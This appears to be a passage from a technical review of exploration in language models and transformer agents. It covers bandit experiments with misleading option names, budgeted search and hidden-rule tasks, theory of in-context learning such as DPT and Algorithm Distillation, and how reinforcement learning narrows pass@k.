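Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, measured what happens when that kind of knowledge is wrong. Their bandit has three options, which give 75, 50 and 25 points in the main version, with no randomness. Trying each option once therefore reveals each option's value. The researchers varied only the names. Some runs used meaningless codes such as "f4tjo5", while others used names that suggest a value, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert" for three fields on a farm. In the misleading version, the best and worst options swapped names.

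The effect was largest when the prompt described a user's tastes and climate and the model had to recommend clothes. The table gives regret as a share of the maximum, so an agent that always picks the best option scores 0 and one that always picks the worst scores 1.

| Clothing task | Meaningless codes | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
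| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| UCB1, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With helpful names, all three models beat UCB1 because they chose the best option immediately, without testing the others first. With misleading names, Qwen3 and OLMo came close to the worst possible result. Misleading names affected Gemini much less. In the farming task, its regret stayed between 0.15 and 0.17 whatever the names, while OLMo's reached 0.97. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and say that firm statistical claims need more runs, but the gaps in the table for Qwen3 and OLMo are far too wide to be explained by a few unlucky runs.

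An agent that trusts names will try the field called "Productive Grassland" first, and it should, since in most places such a field does grow more than a desert. But never trying the other two is hard to defend, because checking each one once would show the agent which field is best for the rest of the run.

The sign of the reward also mattered. When the researchers subtracted 100 points from every reward, making the rewards −25, −50 and −75, the models tried more options, even though the differences between the options had not changed. In a follow-up test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its reward. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch when that reward was below zero. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models respond to a reward according to what such numbers usually mean in text, where positive scores tend to be good. Such an agent may settle for a poor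 option because none of the rewards are negative.

Exploration increased slightly when the prompt included a warning that names may mislead, and a lot when it included an explicit instruction to explore. But with the explicit instruction, the person writing the prompt has already decided whether to explore, which is the decision the experiment was meant to test. When the names were in fact helpful, both additions usually made the results worse.

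### A fixed number of tries

Most real tasks have more than five options and limit how many an agent can try. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three such tasks, each with an easy find that leads away from the best solution:

- *A hidden curve.* The model names a point between 0 and 10 and learns the height of the curve there. Seven of the eight hills are at most 5 high. The eighth is narrow and 20 high.
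- *A tree.* The model reveals the rewards of 772 nodes one at a time, always next to a node it has already seen. Some branches start well and then hardly improve, while others start low and end much higher.
- *Hidden conditions.* The model sets 15 switches to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition, which requires four particular switches to be right at the same time.

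Small steps fail because of the hidden conditions. The 80 copies give no sign of progress until all four switches are right, and a random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them right. An agent that begins with 24 random settings therefore has a 79% chance of finding the combination. An agent that starts from one guess and changes a switch or two at a time tries far fewer combinations of those four, and the other 40 conditions keep rewarding it for changing other switches.

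The comparison program for each task is only a few lines of code. For the curve, it makes 80% of its queries at points scattered over the whole range and the rest near the best point found. There are 48 queries in all, and scores are fractions of the maximum.

| | Hidden curve | Tree | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
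| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, four separate runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

JafariRaviz and colleagues examined failed runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On the curve, the model sampled widely for six queries, then spent the other 42 near low hills. In the tree, it followed whichever branch it entered to the end. Extra queries brought little improvement. GPT-5 scored lower on average on the curve with 48 queries than with 36, although it could have made the same first 36 queries and kept its best result.

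The row with four separate runs is the most informative. The researchers split the 48 queries into four independent attempts and kept the best result. A perfect explorer would gain nothing from this, because it could make the same 48 queries in a single run and remember all of them. Yet GPT-5's score on the tree rose from 0.63 to 0.94. Splitting can help because a bad early choice then spoils only a quarter of the budget. For example, a model might succeed 30% of the time with the full budget and 15% of the time with a quarter of it, because most of the later queries go into a branch it has already chosen. At least one of four fresh starts would then succeed 48% of the time. On the other two tasks, splitting made almost no difference to GPT-5's score.

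Periodic summaries also helped, at least for Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on the curve rose from 0.33 to 0.62 when six summaries replaced the full history. But each summary also listed the stretches of the curve that the model had not yet sampled and included a question about whether the model might be stuck near a local peak. The shorter history may have helped, or the model may have done better because it no longer had to work out where to explore.

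The simple programs had an advantage too, because the people who chose their settings had also designed the traps. GPT-5 ran only with minimal reasoning. The results with more reasoning come from smaller models and are mixed. More reasoning raised GPT-5-nano's score on the curve from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.59 to 0.29.

### Finding hidden rules

In *ODYSSEYARENA*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave more capable models up to 200 steps to work out how an environment behaves. In one of its four environments, the agent has to turn on a set of lights, but each switch may affect several of them according to logical rules that the agent cannot see. People succeeded in 82% of attempts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 44% and GPT-5 in 28%. When the researchers wrote the rules into the prompt, the leading models succeeded almost every time, so their difficulty was in finding the rules.

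Xu and colleagues then read 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and classified the causes of failure, sometimes assigning several to one run.

| Cause | Runs out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Limited exploration, such as settling early on a poor strategy | 38 |
| Memory, such as not using evidence from earlier steps | 27 |
| Repeating invalid actions despite error messages | 13 |
| Inability to plan | 2 |

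These counts rest on the researchers' own judgement, and the harness may explain part of them. To save space, it kept the agent's past actions and their results in the prompt but dropped the model's earlier reasoning. A person who worked out that the third switch does nothing until the fifth light is on would remember it, but the model had to work it out again from the raw record at every step. Some of the 27 memory failures, and perhaps some of the exploration failures, may therefore reflect the harness more than Gemini.

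Repetition is an old problem for language models. In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues used a method called CogEval to test models on finding routes through graphs described in text, and reported that the models got caught in loops. *Playing With AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Zork, a text adventure from 1977 that opens beside a mailbox with a leaflet inside. ChatGPT took out the leaflet, read it, and later came back several times to open the empty mailbox. The paper suggests this happened because models have trouble using information from the middle of a long text, so the record of the first visit had little effect even though it was in the prompt. In the four environments used by Xu and colleagues, the models that repeated failed actions most had the lowest success rates. The repetition could be a cause of the low success rates or a result of failure, since an agent that has run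 out of ideas will also repeat itself.

### People as explorers

Xu and colleagues found that people outperformed every model in three of their four environments. The exception was a power grid in which the output of wind and solar plants rises and falls in hidden cycles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded there in 30% of attempts and people in 25%, although people did better when the researchers counted the best of several tries.

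Success rates like these depend on two skills, gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues separate them with a guessing game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026). One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and then has to name the odd one out. The presses earn nothing and only provide information. Up to three of the buttons are blocked in any round.

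A perfect player wins 67.8% of these games. People won about 61%, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini with extended reasoning. To separate the effect of a player's presses from the effect of its conclusions, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with the evidence from those presses. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of presses and 5.8 through their conclusions. For models with extended reasoning, the losses were 5.1 and 2.9 points. Every model lost more through its presses than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

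The best move in this game is to press the available button that currently looks most likely to be the odd one. A single green is strong evidence that a button is not the odd one, since the odd button shows green only a tenth of the time. People followed this rule more closely than the models did, especially when the most likely button was blocked. The models' weakness here was that they often pressed a button other than the most likely one, not that they settled on one too early. They could still identify the most likely button well enough to name it at the end.

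The comparison is limited because the people were 46 volunteers at a live competition. Their screen also prevented them from pressing a blocked button, while the models could waste a round by naming one. Excluding the games in which a model did this changed the results only slightly.

### Three explanations

Overconfident priors have the most direct evidence, because the models' choices changed when Austin and colleagues changed only the names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the newest model they tested, was affected mainly in the clothing task, where the prompt gave it more background to reason from. But names cannot explain why models cluster their choices around a low peak on a curve whose points are only numbers, or why GPT-4 gave up on a button that differed from the others only in colour.

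Much of the older models' behavior can be explained by their poor use of the history. Newer models have largely overcome this problem when the record is short. GPT-5-mini identifies the best of five buttons from the record without error, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB1 when the options had meaningless names and the prompt contained a summary of past results. The suffix-failure rates from 2024 therefore describe GPT-4 and its contemporaries, not language models in general. The problem persists in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview when the record is long or many variables interact.

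The title of *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* suggests a third explanation for poor exploration, too little deliberation. Guiomar and colleagues ran eight models with both low and high reasoning effort, which tests this directly. More reasoning helped the models interpret evidence much more than it helped them choose what evidence to gather. It cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. The models did reason at length about the presses. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning on the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer.

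That last weakness is the best supported for reasoning models in 2026, because it appears in a task where names don't matter and the models' final conclusions are close to optimal. But the loss is small, at five points out of 68. The gap between people and Gemini 3 Pro Preview is far larger on the hidden light switches, where an agent has to invent the hypotheses as well as test them.

Nearly all of these models had also been trained after pretraining to follow instructions, and often to reason at length. Their failures could come from learning to predict text or from later training that rewarded quick and confident answers, and experiments that vary only the prompt cannot separate these two causes.

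## Could training on prediction alone produce exploration?

Nobody can list everything in a language model's pretraining corpus, and developers train most models further afterwards. Language models' failures on bandit and hidden-rule tasks therefore can't settle what a model can learn from prediction alone. Some researchers have instead trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, from scratch on records of decisions. They know exactly what is in the data, and the objective is the same as in pretraining. On simple tasks, these networks explore about as well as algorithms designed for exploration. Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary text contains what those records contained.

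### Predicting the best action

The strongest case for prediction is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They make each training example as follows:

1. Draw a task at random from a large family, such as bandits with five arms whose average payoffs differ from task to task.
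2. Collect a record of actions and rewards in that task. The actions can be random.
3. Look up the best action, which is possible because the researchers created the task.
4. Adjust the network so that it gives this action a higher probability when it receives the record.

This setup does not reward the network for gathering information. At test time, its weights stay fixed and it starts a new task with an empty record. At each step, software samples an action from the network's probabilities, carries it out and adds the result to the record.

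To see why this produces exploration, start with the penalty for a bad prediction, which is the negative logarithm used in pretraining. Suppose that many training tasks led to the same record, and that A was the best action in 20% of them. If the network gives A a probability of 0.2, its average penalty on those examples is 0.50. At a probability of 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 0.93. The penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so an ideal predictor outputs

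P(a | history) = Σ p(task | history) × P(a is the best action in that task),

where the sum runs over all tasks. Posterior sampling picks a task with probability p(task | history) and takes that task's best action. Its chance of taking action a is the same sum. Drawing actions from the ideal predictor therefore amounts to posterior sampling, although nobody programmed the network to compute a posterior.

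### Two worlds and two arms

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. Arm A pays 80% of the time in world 1 and 20% of the time in world 2, while arm B pays 50% of the time in both. The best arm is A in world 1 and B in world 2, and only pulls of A give any information about which world it is. After one loss on A, the probability of world 1 is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2,

so the ideal predictor names A with probability 0.2. An agent that draws its actions from these probabilities will test A again after five rounds on average. If A has lost twice and never won, the average wait is 17 rounds, and after three losses it is 65. The probability of A never reaches zero, and a few wins bring it back up.

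If the software always takes the most likely answer, as it does when people run a language model at "temperature zero", the agent plays B after the first loss. B wins equally often in both worlds, so its results never change the probabilities, and the agent keeps playing it forever. In world 1, it then scores an average of 0.3 points a round less than it would by playing A. An agent that chooses A whenever the two answers tie gets stuck on B in a quarter of its runs in world 1. The network is the same in both cases, so whether the agent explores depends only on how the software uses the network's output.

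The sampling agent tests A because A might be the best arm, not because the test would be informative. Suppose a button gives no reward but displays the number of the world. Over a thousand rounds, a good player would press it once, at the start. The ideal predictor never predicts pressing it, because that isn't the best action in either world. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit for a newer method that uses the same principle. The agent stays uncertain if it can get the missing information only through actions that an expert who already has it would never take.

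### What the theorem assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that DPT and posterior sampling produce the same distribution over sequences of actions, under these assumptions:

- The network fits the training distribution exactly. Real networks only approach this, with a great deal of data.
- The training data cover every record and state that the network could meet later.
- Whoever or whatever chose the actions in the training records knew nothing about the task beyond what the record shows. Lee and colleagues call this *compliance*.
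- In tasks with several steps, the network also sees which states it has visited and what it has done there in the current episode. This keeps it to one hypothesis for the whole episode, as in posterior sampling. DPT as tested leaves this out, which makes it an approximation in such tasks.

They also derive a bound on regret over K episodes, of the order of

C · H^(3/2) · S · √(A · K),

leaving out logarithms, where H, S and A are again the episode length and the numbers of states and actions. C is the largest factor by which any test task is more common in testing than it was in training. If the network meets a task that had no chance of appearing in training, C is infinite and the guarantee is gone.

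### What DPT learned

On new five-armed bandits, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds, and it still performed well when the rewards were more or less noisy than in training. In another experiment, the payoffs of many arms depended on a few hidden numbers, and the training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. DPT clearly beat that algorithm and nearly matched a specialised one that had the structure built in. It could do so because its training labels were the best actions rather than the recorded ones.

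Lee and colleagues also used a navigation task called Dark Room, in which the agent earns a point for every step it spends on an invisible goal square in a 10-by-10 room. When DPT received a record of random wandering that had earned 1.1 points on average, it then earned 61.5. Starting with no record, it solved each task faster on average than Algorithm Distillation, an earlier method of the same family. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that started from scratch made no significant progress in 40 episodes. DPT also learned to use small camera images to find the right one of four coloured boxes.

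Even the designers often don't know the best action, so Lee and colleagues also tried training DPT on the actions of agents that had learned each task by reinforcement. It did about as well as when trained on the best actions. But all the Dark Room tests used the same kind of room as the training. They trained the network on 80 goal squares and tested it on the other 20, so it had to find a new goal but didn't have to learn how a new kind of world works.

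### Predicting a learner

Algorithm Distillation does not require anyone to know the best action. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first random moves to its final skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the algorithm improves over the course of each history, the transformer has to infer how much the algorithm has learned so far and how it will use that knowledge in its next action.

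The trained network improved by trial and error on new tasks, with no change to its weights. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9-by-9 room, which allows 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. Fewer than 2,000 of these appeared in training, yet the network played nearly optimally on combinations that were mostly new to it. This learning depended on the length of the network's context. It began to appear once the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes. A context of only a few moves is too short to show the player improving, so the network cannot learn to imitate that improvement.

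Laskin and colleagues also trained the network to learn faster than the algorithm it imitated. They kept only every tenth episode of some histories, so the player in them seemed to improve about ten times as fast.

They also trained a second network of the same design on expert play alone, and it failed to explore in most of the environments. The two networks differed most clearly when they were given a record of half-skilled play in Dark Room. The one trained on expert play kept playing at about that level, while the one trained on learning histories improved to nearly optimal play.

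Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove a general result that covers both methods. A predictor comes to imitate the average of what the expert would do, taken over everything the expert may know and the record does not show:

learned policy(a | history) = E[ expert's probability of a | history ].

In Algorithm Distillation, the "expert" is the learning algorithm, which uses only the history, so the average is that same algorithm. If the algorithm learns badly, more data will only make the network copy it more accurately. In DPT, the expert has access to the task, and averaging over the tasks that remain possible gives posterior sampling. Lin and colleagues also prove that transformers of moderate size can carry out UCB-style algorithms and Thompson sampling in several standard settings, so the architecture doesn't prevent a language model from exploring in such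 settings.

| The network predicts | What it learns to do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The best action, from a record made without knowledge of the task | Posterior sampling | Lee and colleagues |
| The next action of a learning algorithm | Learn as that algorithm does | Laskin and colleagues |
| The next action of an expert, from records of expert play | Mostly continue at the level of play in the record | Laskin and colleagues |

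### What expert records leave out

The network trained on experts fails because its first pull determines all its later ones. Suppose the training records come from players who know which world they are in, and who always pull A in world 1 and B in world 2. A network that predicts them perfectly will start with either arm at random. Pulls of A occur in training only in world 1, so if the network pulls A first, it will predict A with probability 1 from then on, however often A loses. In world 2, half of all runs keep pulling A and lose 0.3 points a round.

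The reward has no effect in this example because the players' choices already revealed the answer, which compliance rules out. The network then treats its own random choice as if someone who knew the answer had made it. This is a serious problem for the idea that a language model learns to explore from human writing, because much of that writing comes from people who had already found the answer. A published program doesn't include the versions that crashed, and a cake recipe doesn't list the failed attempts. Even when a textbook describes a wrong approach, its author usually knows the right one.

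But other writing closely resembles a DPT training example. On a help forum, someone reports that a program crashes and lists three fixes that did not work, and someone else replies with the one that does. The person asking chose those fixes without knowing the cause, so the record of failed fixes is compliant, and the reply is the label. Debugging logs and laboratory notebooks are more like the training data for Algorithm Distillation, because the writer learns as the text goes on.

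The result of Lin and colleagues shows that a model trained on such a mixture would average over the people who might write the next line. After a list of failed fixes, that line may come from the person asking, who will try something else at random, or from a stranger who knows the answer. How well the model explores then depends on which of these writers the prompt suggests. It also depends on how much of a person's learning fits in one document, because a scientist's ten years of failed experiments are rarely all in the same file. None of these studies measured how much usable trial and error a text corpus contains, so whether the content of the training data would teach exploration is unsettled, with plausible arguments on both sides. Lee and colleagues leave open what their findings mean for existing language models.

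Krishnamurthy and colleagues found some evidence against the optimistic view. When they sampled GPT-4's button presses from its own stated probabilities, the presses stayed spread about evenly across the buttons. An ideal predictor of the best button would have put more probability on that button as the evidence grew. GPT-4 may still have had this knowledge in some form, since people rarely write down a probability for each option before acting and its training text would therefore have shown few examples of doing so.

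Written text also seldom gives numerical rewards. This may matter less than it seems, because people often write about which of two actions or attempts was better, and a network can learn from such comparisons. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) replaced the rewards in DPT's records with comparisons of this kind. The network still generalised well to new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, with results competitive with those of networks trained on rewards. The training still used the best action as the label, though the paper also presents methods that need no such labels.

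### Getting new behaviour from old demonstrations

Expert records may be more useful if the network is trained to predict something slightly different. *Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) starts with a fork where experts nearly always take the same branch. If 2% of the demonstrations take the other branch, a network that copies the experts needs 50 attempts on average to try it once. An agent that remembers its first attempt and prefers untried branches will try it by the second attempt.

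Their method trains on demonstrations without rewards. Each training example combines a history, a moment from a demonstration, and a number for how much of the state space the history and the rest of the demonstration cover together. The network predicts the expert's action from all three. With separate states, the coverage is

1 / Σ [ 1 / (N(s) + λ) ],

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and λ is a small constant. Treat each branch as one state, set λ to 1 for easy arithmetic, and suppose the agent has already taken the left branch. Going left again gives visits of 2 and 0 and a coverage of 0.75. Going right gives 1 and 1 and a coverage of 1. When the user asks for high coverage at test time, the network therefore favours the branch that it hasn't taken, while still choosing only among things that experts do.

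Wagenmaker and colleagues report gains over ordinary imitation in simulation and on a real robot. So prediction can produce exploration even from demonstrations in which nobody explored. But the designers had to define what counts as new by computing coverage and adding it to the data, and ordinary text doesn't include that number.

### Asking for a high score

A *Decision Transformer* also adds a number to the record of past runs it trains on, labeling each step with the total reward still to come. It learns to predict the action from that total and the state. At test time, the user asks for a high total, and the network produces the actions that went with high totals in the data.

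Requesting a high total goes wrong when luck plays a part. Suppose one action always earns 5 points, while another earns 10 points 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. In the data, every run that earned 10 points contains the gamble. A network asked for 10 points will therefore gamble every time and earn 1 point on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem that such requests select actions with a chance of a very high result rather than a high average. Decision Transformers find the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic or the requested total is one that the best policy would achieve.

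Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that no earlier method of this type had been thoroughly tested in environments with chance. Most tests of learning from logged data had used robot simulations and Atari games, where the same actions nearly always have the same result. The transformer itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The survey reports that a small, simple network given the same kind of request matched the Decision Transformer on most of the simulated movement tasks tested.

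Asking for a higher total than any in the data doesn't produce exploration either. As Lee and colleagues note, the network has never seen which actions go with such a total, so there is little reason to expect sensible ones. Prompting a language model to answer as a successful expert is a similar request with the same weakness. If a model accurately continued the diary of someone who became rich within a week, it would probably describe luck, such as a lottery win, rather than skill.

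### When the predictor's own actions supply the data

Unlike in pretraining, a mistake made while acting can lead a network into situations its training data don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose a network has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step after that wrong too. On average, it gets about 5 steps wrong over 100 steps and about 19 over 200, nearly four times as many. If it recovered after every mistake, it would average 0.1 wrong steps over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

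Lin and colleagues' error bound has the same weakness, because it contains the square of the number of rounds. For DPT, it also contains a factor for how much the training records differ from those the network will produce itself. Suppose the records come from random choices between two arms, and a good agent would always choose the same arm. Over 20 rounds, a random record matches the good agent's about once in a million times, so the bound requires roughly a million times as many records. This is a worst case, but in early experiments Lin and colleagues also found that their networks did poorly when the reward distributions changed or when there were more rounds than in training. Laskin and colleagues had more success with one such change. They trained their network on problems where the good arms were mostly odd-numbered, and it did nearly as well as UCB when the good arms were mostly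 even-numbered.

Poddar and colleagues (2026) respond to this problem by letting the network produce its own records during training. In their example, a prize is behind one of three doors. The teacher can see the prize and always walks straight to it, so it never explores. A network that copies the teacher opens a door at random every time, because nothing in its data distinguishes the doors.

In the next round of training, this network opens a door and the result goes into its record. The teacher then shows the route to the prize. If the network has opened door 1 and found nothing, the teacher goes to door 2 in half of the examples and to door 3 in the other half, so the network learns not to open door 1 again. In the following round, its records contain two attempts. When both have failed, the teacher always goes to the remaining door, and the network learns to do the same. By training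 on its own failed attempts followed by the teacher's right answers, the network learns a systematic search that neither it nor the teacher could do at the start.

DPT's guarantee requires training data that cover every possible record, and four moves over 20 steps already give about 1.1 trillion sequences of moves. The method of Poddar and colleagues needs only the records that the network itself tends to produce. They prove that its gap to posterior sampling grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while with training on fixed records the gap can grow with the square of that number. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot searches for a hidden goal, DPT's success rate was close to zero and the new method's was high. Across 11 environments, the new method earned about twice the reward of other methods with the same exploration budget, and in simulated manipulation it needed up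 to about 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning. It also beat plain imitation, though over only ten trials, on a real robot arm that had to find a cube with its cameras off, using only the positions of its joints and gripper.

Poddar and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, on a simulated task in which a robot arm must use the camera on its wrist to find a peg, then put the peg in a hole. Claude controlled the arm by writing short programs, because Claude almost never succeeded when it chose the movements directly.

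| Success rate, approximate | Everything visible | Wrist camera only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% |
| Teacher | 90% | – |
| Network trained by the new method | – | 78% |

Poddar and colleagues conclude that frontier models still can't explore in context, but their figures support a weaker claim. Claude was 25 points behind the teacher when there was nothing to search for, and 28 points behind the trained network with the wrist camera. Most of the difference may therefore come from handling the peg rather than finding it, and the network had also trained on this task.

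This method uses the same loss function as pretraining, so in that sense prediction alone does produce exploration, both on a real robot and in small bandit problems. But the data now come from the network acting in the environment during training, and a teacher that already knows the answer has to label the results. For a new scientific question or an unfamiliar program, there is no such teacher, and often the only signal is whether the attempt worked.

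## What does reinforcement learning add to a pretrained model, and when does it narrow exploration?

A program can often check whether an attempt worked even when nobody can supply the right move. It can run code against tests, compare an answer with the known one, or detect that a player has reached the goal. Developers of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 use reinforcement learning to train language models on such checks.

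### How a reward changes the model

The model makes several attempts at each task, and these differ because software draws each token at random. A checker gives each attempt a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens in better attempts more probable and those in worse attempts less probable. Researchers call this a *policy gradient* method. Pretraining makes every passage of an existing text more probable, whereas here the model writes the text and the reward determines whether its tokens become more or less probable.

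A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The weight of an attempt in the update is its *advantage*:

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent walks in a circle and then finds the exit, the update makes the circle more likely too. Only over many groups does training separate the moves that help from those that merely happened along the way.

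### What the model never tries

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, where it most needs a new approach.

Suppose a task requires a move that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of making on each attempt. A thousand attempts have a 0.1% chance of including that move, and even a million attempts miss it 37% of the time. More training on the same task won't help until an attempt includes the move.

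Pretraining can make the first success far more likely. On the 20-link chain, where random moves succeed about once in a million attempts, a pretrained model that picks the right move 90% of the time at each link succeeds in 12% of attempts. A group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 65% of the time, and reinforcement learning can then make success nearly certain. But if the model has only a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right move at even one link, it will almost never complete the chain, however good it is at the other 19.

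Training can also make a model drop methods that work. Suppose it solves a puzzle by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 10%. Both earn the same reward, but the updates strengthen A more because it appears more often. Eventually nearly every attempt uses A. That does no harm on this puzzle, but the model may no longer try B on another puzzle where only B works.

### More attempts, fewer solutions

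Researchers look for this loss with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. The model's average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, known as *base models*, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate experiment,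 the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24. On a competition test, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

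Less random sampling doesn't fully explain the loss. When Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems over many attempts.

Someone who wants one answer to a maths question should still prefer the model trained with reinforcement learning, because a correct answer among 128 is useless if nobody can tell which one it is. But an exploring agent can often tell from its environment which attempt worked, so losing rare successes can outweigh the benefit of a higher average success rate.

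### Exploration collapse

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, looked for the same loss in tasks that take many steps. They used small models on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, another grid game; and Sudoku. They use *exploration collapse* to mean that pass@k falls during training while pass@1 rises slightly. They did not see it in ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, or in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In both, pass@1 and pass@8 rose together.

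Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the model is with the descriptions of the environment. They measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model seems to be guessing among. Each square on a Sokoban board can hold one of seven symbols, but the perplexity of the boards was 164, so the model predicted them much worse than a uniform guess among the seven would. A model that can't read the board has little basis for trying different plans.

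The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, including two versions of the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Training | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@8 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| The same, with coordinates | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| The same, after learning to predict moves | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 75.0 |

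Allowing the model eight attempts instead of one raised its success rate on Sokoban by 31 points before training, but by only 8 points after ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that the trained model was mostly repeating the same plan. After training, pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, fell for all four small models on FrozenLake, but on Sokoban it rose for two of them and barely changed for a third. Each figure comes from a single training run.

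*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured exploration without setting any task. Agents had up to 100 steps to learn whatever they could in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and TextCraft (a crafting game with hidden recipes). The researchers had listed checkpoints for each environment, such as places to reach and objects to find, and an agent's *checkpoint coverage* is the share of these it discovered.

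GRPO training on tasks lowered average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 9 steps on average, down from about 50 before training. The models may have explored less partly because they failed to follow an unusual instruction, since training had never included an episode without a task.

Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints and GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%, so not all language models explore poorly. Ye and colleagues also gave each agent's notes to the same untrained Qwen3-4B, which then attempted the tasks. Claude's notes raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from another copy of Qwen3-4B lowered it by 2.2. Notes from poor exploration can therefore be worse than no notes, because they fill the model's context with unhelpful text.

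### Teaching the rules first

Chen and colleagues try to prevent the collapse by teaching the model how the game works before rewarding it for winning. They first give the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets in a sentence added to each board. This cuts the model's perplexity on Sokoban boards from 164 to about 20.

Next, the untrained model plays the game. Before each move, it describes the current board and predicts the board that will follow. Software replaces both descriptions with the true boards from the simulator, and the researchers train the model to reproduce the corrected records. Reinforcement learning starts only after this training. The method gives reinforcement learning a better starting point but doesn't add a separate planner, since the model doesn't use its predictions to compare plans during play.

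On Sokoban, the coordinates alone account for most of the gain in pass@1, from 25.6% to 52.7%. But with coordinates alone, eight attempts are hardly better than one. Extra attempts become useful again only after the model learns to predict moves. On FrozenLake, learning to predict moves accounts for most of the improvement in both pass@1 and pass@8.

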